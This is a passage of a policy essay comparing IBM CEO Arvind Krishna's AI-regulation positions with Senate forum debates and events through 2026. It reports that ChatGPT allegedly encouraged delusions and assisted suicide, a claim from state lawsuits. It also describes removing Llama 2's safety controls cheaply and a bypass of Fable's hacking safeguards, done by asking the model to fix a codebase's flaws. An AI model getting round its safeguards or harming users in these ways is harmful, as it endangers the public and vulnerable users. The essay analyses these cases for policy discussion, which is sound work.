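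Zuckerberg's position otherwise differed from Krishna's. His prepared remarks do not mention licences, liability or rules for particular uses, the three parts of Krishna's proposal. He also said that Meta were not "zealots" about openness and would reconsider if AI came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This threshold is based on capabilities, like the one Altman preferred, but Meta would decide for itself when a model had reached it.

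At the forum, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, challenged Zuckerberg on safety. According to the *Washington Post*, Harris said that his group had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. The public learned of the exchange from people who were there, and the report did not include the model's answers, so outsiders could not judge whether the instructions would have worked.

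If Llama 2 only repeated what a search engine could find, it added little to the danger, and Harris's demonstration did not show that it did more. But Zuckerberg had just listed built-in safeguards as a reason to trust open models, and he did not dispute in his answer that people could remove them cheaply. His defence also weakens as models improve, because a more capable model might explain steps that are hard to find or follow elsewhere.

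The exchange also matters for Krishna's position on liability. A developer that knows someone can remove its model's safeguards for $800 would find it harder to claim later that it could not have foreseen the misuse. A court might then ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable, which adds to the tension between Krishna's support for liability and his support for open models.

### Complaints about the guest list

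Some critics objected to the forum itself. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, said that closed sessions for "tech giants" set a "terrible precedent" for making laws, according to Miller. Hawley complained that the Senate had invited "monopolists" to advise it in private on matters that affected their profits. Before the meeting, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had mocked the guest list as one for staff who wanted their pictures taken with AI celebrities.

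The numbers partly support them. Miller estimates that about 60% of the guests at the first forum were public figures from prominent technology companies. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller she was unhappy with the imbalance at the first because that forum was probably the most visible. But she thought later sessions included more diverse voices.

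The complaint about access applies to IBM as much as to anyone. Krishna could present his case to most of the Senate, while nearly all the people it affected were not in the room, and his proposal suited IBM's business in several ways. But IBM published the statement, so outsiders could criticise it.

The complaint may not discredit the proposal. Altman and Smith also had commercial interests, and they wanted the opposite policy on licences. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to use licences to restrain large companies, while Krishna thought licences would protect those companies from competition. Each side could therefore accuse the other of helping large companies. Corporate influence is a good reason to check who would bear the costs of each proposal, but it doesn't show which proposal was right.

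### From the second forum to the eighth

The dispute continued with different guests at the second forum, on 24 October. Participants discussed whether open-source AI was a national security risk or an opportunity for American companies. Miller reports that the greatest tension was over how much regulation was reasonable. One guest, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had published a manifesto the week before in which he appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Krishna's request for rules on high-risk uses was moderate by comparison.

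On 1 November, the fourth forum covered the kinds of use that Krishna wanted Congress to regulate, including lending, hiring and health care. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, raised the problem that some AI products, such as software sold as a way to judge job candidates from video, may not work for anyone. Krishna's emphasis on bias can obscure this problem. Narayanan suggested that lawmakers consider minimum performance standards for especially consequential decisions. Such standards fit precision regulation well, but they would require more than testing for bias and telling people that they are dealing with AI.

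The sixth forum, on 8 November, was the closest to Krishna's agenda because it covered privacy, liability and open models. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called for rules focused on particular applications. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said most participants agreed that liability should fall on the company best placed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. IBM had proposed a similar principle for online platforms in 2019, and it partly answers how to divide blame between a creator and a deployer, a question Krishna had left open.

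Many participants argued that Section 230 should not protect generative AI, but Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disagreed and wanted Congress to extend the protection to it. He compared generative AI to a search engine, which also responds to a user's request with results based on other people's material. Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge agreed with Krishna that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, but he wanted a specialist digital regulator, which IBM opposed.

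Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, told Miller he was surprised that nobody turned the discussion into a choice between open and closed models. A week earlier, Mozilla had published a statement calling it naive to think that only tight, proprietary control of AI models could protect society. More than 1,700 people signed it, including employees of Meta and Hugging Face and independent researchers such as Narayanan and Deborah Raji. Support for openness, which Krishna shared, therefore extended well beyond companies with a commercial interest in it, though many of the signatories might have rejected the rest of his programme.

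The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Participants discussed whether warnings about AI came from real fear or from a wish to keep competitors out of the market. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected this charge of regulatory capture. The guests included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that critics suspected, as well as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, prominent academics who had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Neither IBM nor Meta was on the list of participants. Russell, by contrast, suspected those who dismissed the risk, saying that the people who put the chance of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

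The rejection is weak evidence about whether Krishna was right, because the people in the room were judging motives and his argument was about effects. A licensing regime could favour large companies even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. Marcus, who supported licences, had made this point in May, when he warned senators that a badly designed system might "keep out the little players".

### The AI Alliance

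On 5 December, the day before the eighth forum, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 organisations that promised to support open innovation in AI. The founding members included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the software company Oracle, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, NASA and universities. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were not among them. The members planned to develop tools for testing AI systems, support open models, help train people in AI and explain its benefits and risks to policymakers.

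The Alliance gave Krishna's argument for openness an organised group of supporters, which it had lacked in September. Despite the Alliance's size, IBM still had a commercial stake in openness, and Meta stood to gain because outside developers could improve technology that it used in its own products. Members did not have to publish their models' weights or support Krishna's views on liability.

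## Where the positions part, and what later events show

The forums ended in December 2023 without agreement on whether Congress should regulate uses of AI or the models themselves. In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, that left room for both. They asked Senate committees to enforce existing laws against harmful uses and look for gaps in those laws, as Krishna might have wished. They also asked for a framework to determine when the government should require tests of a model before release, which was closer to Altman's view. They endorsed the research resource that Krishna had wanted. But the roadmap had no legal force, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on AI. Later evidence comes mostly from Europe, the states, the White House and the courts.

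### Rules on uses and dangerous abilities

Colorado came closest to enacting Krishna's approach. Its 2024 law covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, and gave separate duties to developers and deployers. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and only the state attorney general could enforce the law. These provisions settled several points that Krishna had left open.

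Colorado's legislators postponed the law before it took effect. Musk's company xAI then challenged it in court, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. President Trump had already ordered officials to seek a federal law that would override state AI laws, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explained. IBM also wanted federal law to override state rules, but in 2023 it had wanted Congress to replace them with rules for high-risk uses. Regulating the uses of AI can evidently provoke as much industry opposition as regulating models.

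The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines the two approaches. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on high-risk ones such as credit scoring, and leaves most others alone. It then adds duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

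The largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, has 405 billion parameters, which are mostly its weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the European threshold. A developer above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need a licence, but the Commission can later demand that it withdraw the model.

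California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the largest models, regardless of how customers use those models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, so that version of Llama would fall below it. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's duties will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California requires similar frameworks, gives developers 15 days to report incidents, and protects whistleblowers, but neither state requires developers to get prior approval.

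These laws weaken Krishna's argument that rules for models must burden small companies, because a laboratory with a $2 million budget is far below New York's revenue threshold. The laws may also be too mild. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and a safety plan can be published and still be poor.

The best evidence against relying on use-based rules alone is the case of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic at first held it back from wide release for this reason. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block Mythos's hacking abilities. Three days later the government acted against both models because it had learned of a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government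 directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

A company's security team could make that request, and so could someone planning to break into the company. A regulator can't classify it as low-risk or high-risk from the wording alone, and by the time the intruder's purpose is clear, the damage may be done. Hirono raised this difficulty with Montgomery in 2023, and Mythos made it much more pressing.

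The same case also provides some good evidence for Krishna's position. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that defenders used this ability every day. A rule that suppresses the ability would also prevent defenders from using it to make repairs. Krishna thought Mythos was easier to use than earlier models but not more capable, according to a summary by the transcript site CEOInterviews. IBM still responded to Mythos with a $5 billion project to fix flaws in open-source software. Even if Krishna is right, a model that is easier to use increases the number of people who can carry out an attack.

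The dispute arose even though Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Either the testers missed something important, or officials later overreacted to something minor. Both possibilities strengthen the case for monitoring models after release.

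### Government checks and large firms

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified process would determine which models were covered, based on their cyber capabilities. Participation was voluntary, so developers who declined could leave gaps in coverage. The order expressly did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

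Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of Mythos and Fable, including to foreigners inside the United States and to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Krishna had cited chips as a precedent against licensing, but the government was now controlling AI models much as it had controlled chips.

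Reuters reported that the department had never before used this power from a 2018 export control law, and experts questioned whether it applied, because customers use such models remotely and nobody exports the model itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

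The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that day that Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models, and that the department reserved the right to require a licence again. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration had approved.

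Conner (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so the public did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In a fuller version of the argument, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner wrote that no single step created a licensing regime, but developers had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the next request as voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, had reached the same conclusion in June.

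Conner is right about the pressure on developers, but this system lacks much of what supporters of licences proposed in 2023. A statutory licence would come with published criteria and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals "almost vibes-based". Even Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process. The events of June are therefore better evidence about the dangers of official discretion than about licensing as Altman or Blumenthal imagined it.

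These events are mixed evidence on whether government checks entrench large firms. The first companies to suffer were Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leaders, while small developers were mostly unaffected. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", though if Anthropic did have that strategy, it had gone badly.

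But large firms also had influence that smaller ones would lack. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the crackdown to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose researchers had reported the way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI models but is also one of its largest investors, so the call doesn't look like a simple attack on a rival. Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day, which a start-up with ten employees could not have managed. As part of the settlement, Anthropic began developing common standards for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which is the kind of influence over the rules that Krishna warned about in 2023.

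### The spread of open-weight models

Krishna has more evidence for his position on open-weight models. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Krishna wrote in *Fortune* that it had needed only about 2,000 Nvidia chips and $6 million. The dollar figure understates the cost of such a model because it leaves out research before the final training run. But DeepSeek did show that a company outside the small group of American leaders could build a strong model and give it away.

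By October 2026 he was saying that open-weight models performed nearly as well as the best proprietary ones at 10% to 25% of the cost per token, as the French site Developpez reported in *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*. The next month he forecast that they would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* points out that this is not a forecast of revenue. If his figures for cost also described prices, the open share of spending would be:

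(80 × price ratio) / (80 × price ratio + 20)

If the proprietary companies lost four-fifths of the tokens, their competitors would receive 8/28 of the money, or about 29%, at a price ratio of 0.10, and 20/40, or 50%, at a ratio of 0.25. The proprietary companies would still receive at least half the money in both cases.

IBM would benefit if the forecast came true. In July its shares fell by as much as 26% in a day after it said that customers were moving money to AI, according to Axios' *This "will rattle many": IBM stock tanks as AI budgets shift* (2026). Cheaper models could leave those customers with more to spend on IBM's software. Krishna argued in *Fortune* in November that companies should not ration AI, and that running it now costs more than training it.

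The United States has never required a licence to publish weights, and smaller companies have had good open models to build on. The growth of these models also can't show what a licensing regime would have done to them. Supporters of licensing can reply that releasing weights is irreversible and becomes more dangerous as open models improve. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on such models work only at certain points.

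Foreign models make open weights even harder to control. Krishna estimated that China was about six months ahead in open-weight models, and a US licensing requirement would not stop a Chinese company from publishing one. His earlier warning that regulation sends work offshore is therefore stronger for open weights than for models sold as a service. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating even domestic open-weight models.

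### Liability in the courts

Lawsuits against OpenAI are now a serious test of Krishna's claim that liability makes companies careful. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

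By early December, no reported judgment in the suits had settled whether OpenAI misled its users, whether ChatGPT caused the harm, or whether Section 230 or the right to free speech protects the chatbot's answers. But the suits show that officials can bring a large case against an AI company without waiting for Congress to write a liability law, much as IBM had argued.

An earlier case went a little further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge let her argue that the app was a defective product and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was at fault.

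There are also signs that lawsuits change what companies do. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about five weeks later the company introduced parental controls. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats that November. These changes fit Krishna's theory, but the companies also faced bad publicity and questions from regulators, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. The changes also came after people had died. Waiting for a lawsuit to prompt changes would be a poor safety policy for harms that are rare and much larger, such as an attack on a power grid.

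The OpenAI suits won't resolve how to divide blame between a creator and a deployer, the hardest part of Krishna's proposal. OpenAI both built ChatGPT and offers it to the public, with no bank or other customer between them. A case about a business that modified an open-weight model would reveal more about the liability IBM and its customers might face.

### Krishna's position in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Krishna was asking Congress for less than IBM had in 2023. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, an October 2025 interview, he said he wanted federal legislation and regretted that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed. When Axios asked what rules the federal government should impose, he named only existing laws, such as those on mail fraud and consumer finance, whereas Montgomery had asked for new duties on high-risk uses.

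That December, Krishna told Trump that export controls were keeping American AI systems out of allied markets because the systems contained restricted chips, New India Abroad reported. The controls he criticized were part of the chip regulation he had earlier presented as a model.

In 2026 Krishna accepted government review of the models themselves, which his 2023 article had left out. On 5 May, as officials examined models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for security risks, he told Fox Business that the reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but that he did not want a "bloated bureaucracy".

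IBM applauded Trump's order on the day he signed it. Krishna's *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026) praised the order's aim of securing AI and open-source software and mentioned IBM's own work in that field, but did not discuss the 30-day review. He was more specific the next day at an Axios event in New York (*IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order*, 2026). CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation* quotes him as wanting light guardrails that let the government intervene when it has "some evidence that something may be too dangerous".

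In another extract from the same interview, CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, Krishna called the arrangement "not quite voluntary", because it was hard to refuse a president and the government could stop buying from companies that declined. He still thought it was the right approach.

Much of this fits his earlier view. He had always objected to the cost and delay of licences, and a review lasting a few weeks costs far less than a long application to a new agency. IBM had promised in September 2023 to test its models before release, and a month later he called fears about AI and national security well founded. The order also stated that it gave no power to require licences.

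Krishna had, however, changed his position on one important point. In 2023 he wanted the government to regulate how people use AI, while the 2026 order selects models by what they can do, before the public has used them. He supported the order even though he knew the government could punish a refusal. The change also put little burden on IBM. Its business depends much less on releasing the most powerful models than OpenAI's or Anthropic's does, so the reviews would mostly apply to other companies.

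His remarks came nine days before the action against Anthropic, so they can't count as approval of it. He appears to have made no public comment on the withdrawal. His standard doesn't settle the matter, because he had not said how strong the evidence of danger must be or who should judge it, and the government had some evidence, which Anthropic thought trivial. In November he returned to a more familiar theme, telling the Indian news agency IANS that Europe was the only place that regulated so hard "that innovation becomes hard" (*India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage*, 2026).
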